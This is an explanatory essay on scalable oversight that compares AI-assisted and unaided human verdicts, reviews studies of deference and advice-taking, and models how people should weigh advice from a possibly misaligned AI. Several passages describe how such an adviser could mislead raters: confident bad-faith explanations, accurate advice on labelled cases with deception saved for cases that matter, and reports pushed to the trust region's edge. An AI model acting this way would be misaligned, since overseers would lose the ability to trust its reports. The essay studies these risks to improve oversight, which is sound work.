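# Disagreement between AI-assisted and unaided human judgment as an oversight signal

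## The two judgments and what a difference between them could mean

AI developers pay people to judge what their systems write, and some have tested AI assistants that help with the judging. A person may judge the same output differently with an assistant than alone. The overseer, whoever is responsible for the AI system and acts on the judgments, then has two judgments of the same case and may learn something from how they differ.

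Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's sentence that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C and marks it false, then reads an AI fact-checker's analysis and marks it true. The rater is hypothetical, but the analysis is one that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) print in *Human-AI Complementarity* as a typical output of the assistant they built at Google DeepMind. It splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs in a day. It cites a web page that gives adults' daily need as 40 mg and a US government database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of raw strawberries. The verdict is "Accurate", with 95% confidence. Further down, the list of evidence includes a quotation from a paper on berries that puts fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The database figure is above that range, and 100 g of strawberries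 at the bottom of the range would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict is probably still right, but only a rater who read the evidence would know about the discrepancy.

The rater's first verdict is an *unaided judgment*, made without seeing anything from an AI adviser. An *assisted judgment* is one made after seeing an AI's answer, evidence, critique or argument. A *changed verdict* is a case on which one person's two judgments differ. To score it, researchers need a *reference label*, the answer they treat as correct. A change from wrong to right is a *helpful change*, and a change from right to wrong is a *harmful change*. Jain and colleagues took their reference labels from the majority vote of three raters with special training in fact-checking, so those labels are themselves human judgments, though more careful ones.

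Another common measure is the *break-even ratio*, which is how many times more likely a wrong verdict must be to change than a right one for advice to raise accuracy. The ratio is above one for people who are usually right, because they have more right verdicts that could change than wrong ones. When the judgment is a number, such as a probability, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

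### Why developers want human verdicts, and why they add AI help

Developers train their AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. If raters approve false sentences, the model will learn to write more of them. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, finds human judgments at every stage of training AI to behave as people want, from choosing data to supervising systems in use. AI judges now do some of this work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that human feedback may become less central, but observes that it is still central to safety training and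 evaluation.

RLHF relies on outputs being easier to judge than to produce, but on hard tasks judging them may still be too hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one did what the client wanted. A rater who cannot judge the content, or is too tired to, may fall back on a rule like "longer is better", and training will then reward length. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness at all on research tasks where good work is hard to recognise. Raters also make mistakes on much shorter text. When people without an assistant checked single sentences for Jain and colleagues, 75.1% of their ratings matched the reference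 label, while the AI fact-checker's own ratings matched it on 87.7% of the sentences.

In the contract example, a second AI helps the person by looking for flaws and pointing to a few lines, which the person can judge quickly. *Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well alone. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term *amplified oversight*, since "scalable" could also mean handling many outputs. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it.

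Given that goal, a changed verdict is not a failure, since an assistant that never changed anyone's judgment would be useless. But in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the early stages of the fact-checking work, Bridgers (2024) already worried about raters who "abdicate their agency" and accept whatever the assistant gives them.

### Four explanations of a changed verdict

The rater changed their verdict from false to true. At least four different things could explain the change, and the two recorded verdicts would be the same in each case.

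The analysis may have supplied something the rater lacked. Perhaps the rater didn't know how much vitamin C an adult needs, saw the figure of 40 mg, made the comparison and changed the verdict as a result. The new verdict then rests on the rater's own reasoning plus a fact, which is what scalable oversight is for. The adviser can also help without adding a new fact. A critique that points out a contradiction between pages 40 and 900 of a contract may decide the verdict, even though the contract already contains both passages.

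The rater may instead have deferred to the assistant, clicking to agree after seeing "Accurate" and 95%. Shah and colleagues worry that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation by the AI might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there. When the assistant is right more often than the rater, deferring improves the rater's accuracy on average. But an overseer who treats the copied verdict as a human check on the AI is counting the AI's judgment twice. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow automated output, or the absence of an alert, over contrary information.

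A third possibility is that the rater did check, and the adviser misled them anyway. The adviser may do this by mistake. Software confirmed that every quotation in the DeepMind display came from the web page, but the assistant chose the pages and passages, and the display carries a warning that the evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Even genuine quotations can make a verdict look firmer than it is, as in the mild case of a summary that uses the 58.8 mg and leaves out the "5 to 50". Shah and colleagues also consider a misaligned system, one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Such a system might confidently give answers that it knows are incorrect but that stand up to human scrutiny, and support them with convincing explanations made in bad faith. Telling raters to read more carefully is a sensible response to deference, but it helps much less when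 the adviser writes its answers to withstand careful reading.

Finally, the difference between the two judgments may have nothing to do with the analysis, because people change their minds on a second look even without advice. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found one person who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges where the same person had scored both. In 136 of these pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

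That 20% does not carry over to true-or-false verdicts, because scores can vary more on a 100-point scale and many of the unstable ones concerned things like greetings, on which hardly anyone has a real preference. Some of the instability looks like carelessness, though. One person gave both a 47 and a 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and fact-checkers can misread a sentence too. To measure how often verdicts change without advice, a study needs a comparison group that judges the same cases twice and sees no advice in between. If, say, 5% of verdicts flip in that group and 12% flip among people who read an analysis, the adviser can account for only about 7 of the 12 percentage points.

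More than one explanation can also apply to the same change. A rater may take one fact from the analysis and defer to the AI on the rest. Knowing the right answer does not show which explanation applies, since a rater can go from wrong to right by copying a correct verdict without thinking.

### Disagreement, and two ways to look for a change

A *human–AI disagreement* is a case in which the unaided human verdict differs from the AI's answer, whether or not the human later changes that verdict. Disagreements are far more common than changed verdicts. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and estimated that people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in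 13% of all cases, and people adopted its answer in 20% of those. At those rates, verdicts changed in roughly one case in ten, so an overseer who logged only the changes would miss about 70% of disagreements.

People can also change their verdicts when the AI hasn't disagreed with them. Berger and colleagues assume that nobody abandons a verdict the AI agrees with. This is a fair approximation, but the evidence on second looks suggests that it cannot be exactly true. Some assistants also give no verdict. For example, one version of the DeepMind assistant gave raters only search results and quotations.

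Disagreement between people and an AI can be informative even when the people haven't seen the AI's advice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and possible lies by models. On 12.7% of the items, the most common answer among three unaided raters was right and the AI's answer was wrong, so the raters could have corrected the AI. The reverse was true on 15.5%.

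To observe a changed verdict directly, researchers need a *within-person design*, which compares the same people's judgments with and without advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms on a five-step scale of suspicion. Four weeks later they graded the same images again, with both an AI's output and their own first grades in view. The researchers warn that the changes therefore reflect reassessment, not an independent reading with AI. The study also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking twice, because it had no second reading without the AI.

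A *between-group design* compares different people, some with advice and some without. Jain and colleagues tested their assistant this way, with ten separate pools of raters. Such designs can measure *over-reliance* (following wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice) only by inference. For example, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies rulings that courts make when one side fails to respond. It counts over-reliance where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers got right, so no individual reviewer in that count changed a verdict.

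Similar average accuracy can hide opposite differences on different sets of questions. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, raters were 62.5% accurate unaided and 61.7% accurate when they saw up to three candidate answers from an AI. But on the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% unaided and 20.6% with help, while on the questions it got right, the assisted raters were 7.3 percentage points more accurate. Shi and colleagues caution that these are differences between conditions and not proven effects of the assistance.

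Between-group studies have the clear advantage of not asking the same person for two verdicts, since giving the first can alter the second. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. A within-person study that collects the unaided judgment just before the advice may therefore underestimate how much people defer when they don't have to decide first.

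### When the verdict stays the same

If the rater had been shown the analysis and still marked the strawberry sentence false, an overseer might take that as a sign of independence. That could be right, as the rater may have found the "5 to 50" and decided that the claim was too strong. But the rater may equally have skipped the analysis. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check data-driven articles, one participant stopped using the AI checker for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong, so any verdict this person kept after that had not been tested against the checker's analysis.

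People also reject advice after reading it and understanding that it is probably better than their own answer. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could revise an answer whenever the AI disagreed with it. The treated group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They kept answers that were right about 25% of the time instead of accepting recommendations they knew were 85% accurate.

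Averages leave the same doubt about whether people used the help. With two versions of the DeepMind assistant, one showing only search results and the other showing arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate", raters were about as accurate as they were without help, whether the AI's own answer was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues concede that raters may have ignored the assistance. A record of what people looked at would help. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could click to open the evidence behind an AI's verdict, and afterwards they ticked the sources they had used. People can open a page without reading it, and they misreport their reasons, but such a record at least identifies those who never opened the evidence.

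Agreement between a person and an AI therefore proves little by itself. Similarly, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts training on people's approval only if someone audits that approval against independent measures of oversight quality. Unaided judgment could be one such measure, though it may be a poor one on hard tasks.

### Which verdict should count

The strawberry sentence can enter the training data with only one label. If developers always use the assisted judgment, then wherever raters defer, one AI is effectively grading another, and the fact-checker's errors are passed to the next model as human judgments. If they always use the unaided judgment, the assistance serves no purpose, and they again depend on people who could not read the contract. Experimenters can check both verdicts against a reference label, but an overseer usually has no such label, because nobody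 yet knows the answer in the cases that most need oversight. This leaves open when the unaided verdict should take priority, and when the difference is a reason to trust neither verdict and ask someone else.

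## What theory says about a changed verdict

An overseer who cannot tell why a particular verdict changed may still be able to work out whether changes help on average. For yes/no questions, this takes simple arithmetic and a reference label for each case. The problem is harder when the AI might be misaligned, because the labels may be missing in exactly the cases where it misleads people. Economists have worked out how much an adviser's report should change a person's judgment in that situation.

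### Counting helpful and harmful changes

Suppose raters judge many yes/no questions alone and then judge them again with advice. Let *a* be their unaided accuracy, *h* the share of their right verdicts that they change, and *b* the share of their wrong verdicts that they change. With only two possible answers, every change to a right verdict is harmful and every change to a wrong one is helpful. Harmful changes then make up ah of all cases and helpful changes (1 − a)b, so accuracy changes by

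(1 − a)b − ah.

The chance that a changed verdict is right is the helpful changes divided by all the changes:

(1 − a)b / [(1 − a)b + ah].

Advice raises accuracy when (1 − a)b is larger than ah. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)h turns this into

b/h > a/(1 − a),

and the right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It is 1 for people who are right half the time, 4 at 80% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The same condition settles whether a changed verdict is more likely right than wrong, because helpful changes are more than half of all changes exactly when they outnumber the harmful ones. So if advice has raised accuracy on a set of yes/no questions, the second verdict is the better bet for a changed case picked at random from that set.

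The rate at which raters change their verdicts cannot show on its own whether advice helps. For example, two groups of raters might each be 80% accurate alone and change 14% of their verdicts after advice. If the first group changes 10% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, it makes 8 harmful and 6 helpful changes per 100 cases, so 43% of the changed verdicts are right and accuracy falls by 2 points. If the second group changes 2.5% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, it makes 2 harmful and 12 helpful changes, so 86% of the changed verdicts are right and accuracy rises by 10 points.

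The formula also rearranges to (b + h) × [b/(b + h) − a], so any pair of rates moves accuracy towards b/(b + h). For the less selective group this level is 75%. The same rates that lowered this group's accuracy by 2 points would raise the accuracy of raters who start at 60%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same accounting to a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers, and reports that for one small model the two rates barely changed from round to round. If the less selective raters' rates were as stable, a second round of advice would lower their accuracy from 78% to 76.8%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 75%.

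Comparing accuracy before and after advice shows whether more answers were corrected or spoiled, but not how many of each. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same accounting and illustrates the gap with an older experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 maths problems, reviewed its own answers, and ended with 183 right. It may have spoiled eight right answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine of its errors. Only a record of both answers to each problem would show which happened.

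The two rates can also change when the same reviser gets a different adviser or different problems. Reitich gave Llama 3.2, a small language model, Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Rates pooled over easy and hard problems could also predict badly once the mix of problems changed. An overseer who measures *h* and *b* on a labelled sample should expect them to hold only for similar cases with the same adviser.

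Raters can also score well on this accounting without exercising good judgment. If they defer to the AI in a randomly chosen share *f* of their disagreements with it, their accuracy rises on average by *f* times the difference between the AI's accuracy and their own. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was 12.6 points more accurate than their unassisted raters, so raters who copied all of its verdicts would have gained 12.6 points and easily cleared the break-even ratio.

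Thoughtless copying can still serve as a baseline. If every task had two possible answers, the adoption rates that Berger and colleagues estimated would mean about 7.1 helpful and 2.6 harmful changes per 100 cases, a gain of 4.5 points. People who changed the same number of answers, but chose at random which disagreements to change them on, would have gained about 2.3 points. On these figures, roughly half of the benefit came from telling good advice from bad, and the rest from the AI being right more often than the people were.

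### An audit of language models that change their answers

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) used this accounting to audit language models that reconsider a decision after another assistant disagrees. Their main test had 1,989 yes/no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model answered each question once, then reconsidered that answer separately under three prompts. In the first, it was only asked to think again. In the second, it was also told that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without any reasons. The third was the same as the second, except that it described the other assistant as a specialist in the field.

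This is the machine equivalent of a within-person design, and it includes a control that many studies of people lack, a plain request to think again. GPT-4o mini, for instance, abandoned 2.8% of its right answers when nobody disagreed, 10.0% when an anonymous assistant did and 16.9% when a specialist did.

The table gives the results for specialist dissent. The break-even ratios follow from each model's accuracy before revision.

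| Model | Accuracy before | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio b/h | Break-even ratio | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
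| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Tang and Lin do not rank the last four models against the other five, because those four answered at most 250 questions each, with different prompts. Every model in the table was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But eight of the nine started with so many more right answers than wrong ones that their corrections did not make up for the right answers they lost. Llama and Mistral came close to making up the loss, while the other six fell well short.

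Claude Opus 4.8 is the exception, but only narrowly. It changed 7 of 249 answers, four for the better and three for the worse, so one more harmful change would have erased its gain. It changed 1.4% of its right answers and 14.8% of its wrong ones, the same rates as when nobody disagreed with it. It may be an exception because it mostly ignored the specialist, rather than because it weighed the specialist's dissent well.

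The audit also measured a case like that of the two groups of raters who both changed 14% of their verdicts. Calling the dissenter a specialist made Llama and Mistral reverse their answers more often by similar amounts, 5.2 and 5.0 points. Llama lost 3.8 points of accuracy as a result, while Mistral lost no detectable amount. In a later test, the anonymous and specialist dissenters both gave the same short argument. GPT-4o mini fixed 70.0% of its errors in that test, but its accuracy still fell by 19.7 points because 91.8% of its first answers had been right and it abandoned 27.7% of those correct answers.

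The percentages themselves do not transfer to people with AI advisers, because the revisers were language models, and the five in the full test were no newer than 2025. The advice also differs. Tang and Lin's dissenter always disagreed, whether the first answer was right or wrong, so its dissent carried no information and the model had only the excerpt to help it decide which answers to change. A competent adviser disagrees more often with wrong verdicts. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the rater's, it disagrees with 10% of the rater's right verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones. That is already a ratio of 9, and a rater who is 80% accurate needs only 4 to break even.

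But a misaligned adviser can choose when to disagree. It could give accurate advice on thousands of routine cases, including all those an overseer has labelled, and save its misleading advice for a few cases that matter. Rates measured on the labelled cases would then look excellent.

### Advice from an adviser that may be misaligned

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how a person should use advice that may come from a misaligned adviser. In their model, the person has some private information about a question and must choose an action. The adviser, which could be an AI, has other information and reports how likely each answer is. With a known probability, the adviser is aligned and reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned and can report anything.

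The person chooses in advance a rule that assigns an action to every combination of report and private information. To score a rule, Dworczak and Smolin take its average payoff with the truthful adviser and its average payoff with the most damaging possible adviser, and weight the two by the probability of alignment. They assume the worst because nobody knows what form misalignment would take, so the best rule gives the highest payoff the person can guarantee without that knowledge.

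They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a *trust region*, a connected set of reported beliefs. If the report falls inside the region, the person takes it at face value and combines it with their private information by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the report falls outside, the person first replaces it with the closest belief on the region's boundary, then applies Bayes' rule in the same way. The closest belief is the one in the region that would lead to the smallest loss if the person acted on it and the original report were true.

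On a yes/no question, a report is a single probability, and the trust region is an interval that contains the *prior*, the probability before anyone sees any evidence. Dworczak and Smolin show that when the probability of alignment, α, is one half or less, the interval contains only the prior, so the person ignores the adviser. As α rises above one half, the interval widens steadily, and it covers everything from 0 to 100% only when alignment is certain.

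The strawberry sentence can serve as an example. Suppose that true and false start out equally likely, that a truthful AI's reports would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that mistakes in either direction are equally costly. The rater's own evidence may be weak or strong and favours neither side in advance. In this symmetric case a formula from *Robust Trust* puts the ends of the interval at

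1/2 ± [1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)] / 2α.

| Probability of alignment | Reports the rater takes at face value | Strongest odds that any report can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | only 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 80% | 33% to 67% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 11 to 1 |

Say the rater's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1, and the AI reports a 95% chance that the sentence is true. Taken at face value, the report gives odds of 19 to 1 for "true", so the combined probability of "true" is 86% and the rater should change the verdict. If the probability of alignment is 80%, the report should count as only a 67% chance that the sentence is true. The combined probability is then 41%, and the rater should stay with "false". At 90% alignment the rater should change the verdict, but only just. In this example, a rater whose own evidence is stronger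 than the odds in the last column of the table should keep the unaided verdict, however confident the AI's report is.

The limits are so tight that even a rater who is 99% sure the adviser is aligned should treat a report of 99.9% as if it were 92%.

The rater can accept moderate reports, those inside the region, without any discount even when the adviser could be hostile, because only a truthful adviser sends them. If the sentence is probably true, a hostile adviser does the most damage by pushing the rater as far as possible towards "false", so it sends reports at or beyond the edge of the region. In the 80% example, a truthful adviser reports more than 67% in about 26 of every 100 cases, and in those cases the sentence is true 84% of the time on average. A hostile adviser sends such reports in another 10 cases, and there the sentence is true only 25% of the time. Averaged over all 36 cases,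 the sentence is true 67% of the time, which is exactly the edge of the region.

The region need not be symmetric. Dworczak and Smolin give an example in which the person wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible. They find that penalising errors more heavily when the statement is true shifts the region towards higher probabilities. The person already leans towards higher estimates and reacts less to further news in that direction, so a hostile adviser has less to exploit there.

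In practice, they suggest fixing the limits beforehand. For example, a radiology department might use a model's intermediate probabilities of cancer unchanged but cap the extreme ones. Near-certain output would still be strong evidence, but doctors would need more evidence, such as another test, before reaching a near-certain conclusion.

### Why one half, and when less is enough

The threshold of one half is easiest to see with an adviser that knows the answer. If the adviser is equally likely to be aligned and give the right answer or misaligned and give the wrong one, its advice is no better than a coin flip. If misalignment is more likely than not and a misaligned adviser always lied, the person could beat chance by doing the opposite of what it advised. But a misaligned adviser can tell the truth just often enough to keep the advice right half the time.

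The more possible answers there are, the harder it is for a misaligned adviser to make its reports uninformative. Suppose one of four clauses in a contract is faulty, the adviser knows which, and the probability that the adviser is aligned is 40%. Whichever clause is faulty, the adviser names it at least 40% of the time. For the report "clause 1" to be uninformative, the adviser would have to name clause 1 equally often whichever clause was faulty, and so at least 40% of the time. The same is true of the other three clauses, so the probabilities of the four reports would add up to at least 160%, which is impossible. A misaligned adviser can make all four reports uninformative only if the probability of alignment is 25% or less.

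Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold always lies between one over the number of possible answers and one half. Its exact value depends on what the adviser knows, and low thresholds also require that the person can use the extra detail. For someone who can only approve or reject and has no private information, the threshold is at least one half and usually higher.

In that case the best rule is generally to trust every report or none. Let G be the expected gain from approving the cases that a truthful adviser would recommend, and L the expected loss from approving the ones it would not. A person should follow the adviser only when the probability that it is aligned is above the larger of G and L, divided by G + L. If L is three times G, that threshold is 75%, and below it the person should reject everything. An overseer who asks for only a yes or no from someone who knows nothing about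 the case is therefore in about the worst position to use an adviser whose alignment is in doubt.

### How this differs from ordinary updating

An ordinary Bayesian needs to guess how a misaligned adviser behaves. One simple guess is that it reports a random number. In the strawberry example with 80% alignment, a report of 95% would then count as 86%, because there is a 20% chance that it means nothing. Under the worst-case assumption it counts as 67%. A report of 60% would count as 58% if misaligned advisers report at random, but it stays at 60% under the worst-case assumption, which discounts only confident advice.

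Dworczak and Smolin show that their rule is still consistent with Bayes' rule, because it is the ordinary Bayesian response to the adviser that does the most damage. A person who follows it can't assume that the adviser is less harmful than that.

Ordinary updating can also change the person's opinion of the adviser. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), people revised how reliable they thought a source was according to how expected its claim was. This is reasonable in principle, because a disagreement is evidence about the adviser as well as about the case. If a source has an 80% chance of being fully reliable and otherwise answers at random, and it affirms something the listener thought only 5% likely, then by Bayes' rule the listener's belief in the claim should rise to 32%,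 and the chance that the source is reliable should fall to 29%.

The strength of that evidence depends on how well founded the 5% is. A rater with solid reasons for it learns a lot about the adviser from the disagreement, but a rater who knows little about the task learns very little and may end up distrusting an adviser because it was right. This is awkward for scalable oversight, because people turn to AI help mainly on tasks where their own expectations are unreliable.

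### How well the assumptions hold

The hardest assumption to accept is that the person knows the probability that the AI is aligned. In the strawberry example, raising it from 80% to 90% reversed the verdict, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it that precisely. Nor is it a frequency that an overseer can count. If a company uses one AI assistant for 10,000 judgments, an 80% probability of alignment means there is a 20% chance that all 10,000 come from a hostile adviser, not that about 2,000 of them do. This difference matters to an overseer who has to avoid a disaster, though not to one who cares only about the average outcome.

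In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a decision-maker who does not know whether an AI is aligned but can check its reports against established data. Their example shows that this check may achieve little. A risky treatment is known to work for 40% of patients, and an AI may use some attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. In the worst case, the same is true, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known data, and the doctor treats 60% of all patients, none of whom benefit.

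Limiting how many decisions the AI can influence does work in Fudenberg and Liang's model. If doctors know that only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause at most that 1% to receive treatment they do not need. This differs from a trust region, which limits how far one report can move a verdict. An overseer without a good estimate of the AI's alignment could reasonably want both limits, although each also gives up part of what an aligned adviser could offer.

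The worst case may be too pessimistic, because a misaligned AI's goal might only partly conflict with the person's. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model an AI that sees a string of ones and zeros and is built to make a person guess "one" as often as possible, while the person wants to guess correctly. Guessing "one" could stand for approving an output. The person knows the AI's goal and how it chooses its signals, so a person who updates correctly cannot do worse by listening.

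The possible gain is modest, though. Among the signalling schemes that best serve the AI's goal, even the one most helpful to the person raises their score to at most 1.5 times what it would be without advice. The largest improvement in Yachbes and Tardos's examples is about 26%. If the digits are independent, the person gains nothing. So a milder form of misalignment removes the danger in this model, but only because the person understands the AI thoroughly, and the advice may still be worthless.

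Dworczak and Smolin also assume that, given the true answer, the person's private information is independent of the adviser's. But people and AI systems often draw on the same material. A rater may remember the vitamin C figure from the same database that the fact-checker cites. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, examine what happens when people overlook this overlap and treat the AI's information as independent of their own.

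One of their examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A single alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent alarms raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI has only reproduced the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who believes it is 83.1% greatly overestimates it.

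Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the overlap is low, even people who double-count do better with the AI than without it. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and it would be better to withhold its advice until it improves. When it is high, the best option is always either the person alone or the AI alone. An AI can become more capable by drawing more evidence from the same pool, but this does not reduce the overlap, so better models alone will not stop people from double-counting.

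Overlapping evidence also changes what a disagreement means. Suppose the AI has all of the person's evidence plus an equal amount that the person lacks, and both simply average what they have. If the AI's estimate is 10 points above the person's, the new evidence alone must average 20 points above the person's estimate, because the shared half pulls the AI's average down. A disagreement then deserves more attention than its size suggests, and agreement deserves less. This holds only if the AI reports its estimate honestly, since a dishonest AI can produce a gap of any size.

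Dworczak and Smolin note that in their model the person would never want to disclose private information to the AI. This is a reason to record an unaided verdict where the assistant cannot see it, since an adviser with access to a person's beliefs and the reasons for them can tailor its message to them.

Their adviser also sends only a probability, which leaves the person's private information unchanged. AI assistants send arguments and evidence, which can change how people read their own evidence. A rater who started at 3 to 1 for "false" may finish the analysis thinking that the case for "false" was never that strong. A cap on the AI's stated confidence then protects very little, because the AI has also changed the rater's view of their own evidence. Recording a verdict before the advice preserves what the rater thought, but it can't make the rater weigh the two sides correctly afterwards.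 Raters can give the AI too much weight or too little, since people also tend to overweight their own first estimate.

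## Experiments on how people take advice

Psychologists were measuring how far people move towards advice long before AI assistants existed. Most of their experiments compare each person's answer before seeing the advice with their answer afterwards. The advisers are usually other people, and the questions usually have a numerical answer, such as the distance between two cities.

### First estimate, advice, final estimate

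Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the *judge-advisor system*, the set-up that most of this research uses. A judge is responsible for the final answer, and one or more advisors can only recommend one. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that earlier research had mostly studied either groups of equals or individuals deciding alone. A patient who asks a doctor for advice fits neither. Sniezek and Buckley used real participants as advisors, but in many later experiments the advice is an earlier participant's answer or a made-up number generated by a computer.

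In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering all 15 questions, the students saw each one again with their first answer and another student's estimate, which a computer had picked at random from a pool of 50. They then gave a final answer. They never saw the correct dates, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

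The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Yaniv's sample question, about the year the Suez Canal opened, has a first estimate of 1905 and advice of 1830. A student who then settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, 1 means the student adopted it outright, and 0.5 means the student averaged the two estimates. The canal opened in 1869, so the first estimate was 36 years too late and the advice 39 years too early. Their average is less than two years off, while an answer of 1885 is 16 years off.

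The average weight on advice in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. They had no good reason to favour their own answers, because the advice came from similar students and was slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years against 56 for their own answers. Yaniv had no comparison group that answered twice without advice, so reconsidering the question could explain some of the movement. It probably explains little, since people who reconsidered without advice would often move away from it, and fewer than 5% of final answers fell outside the range between the first answer and the advice.

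### How much people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions, a tendency psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. They also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they earn it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The weight depended on how the experimenters described the adviser. It was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, for instance from a novice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice, for instance from an expert. Participants' age and gender made no detectable difference.

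These figures mostly measure how people respond to a description, because Bailey and colleagues could classify the advice as accurate or inaccurate for only 35% of the results. They also found signs that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be below 0.39. The weight also varied between datasets. It was 0.16 in one on life expectancy in different countries and 0.71 in another on car purchases.

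Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Consistent with this, the more accurate half of the students, who presumably had more reasons for their estimates, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. Another explanation is that people believe their own opinions are better. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved (2011)* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of others, despite identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. Either explanation could account for this difference.

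### What an average weight hides

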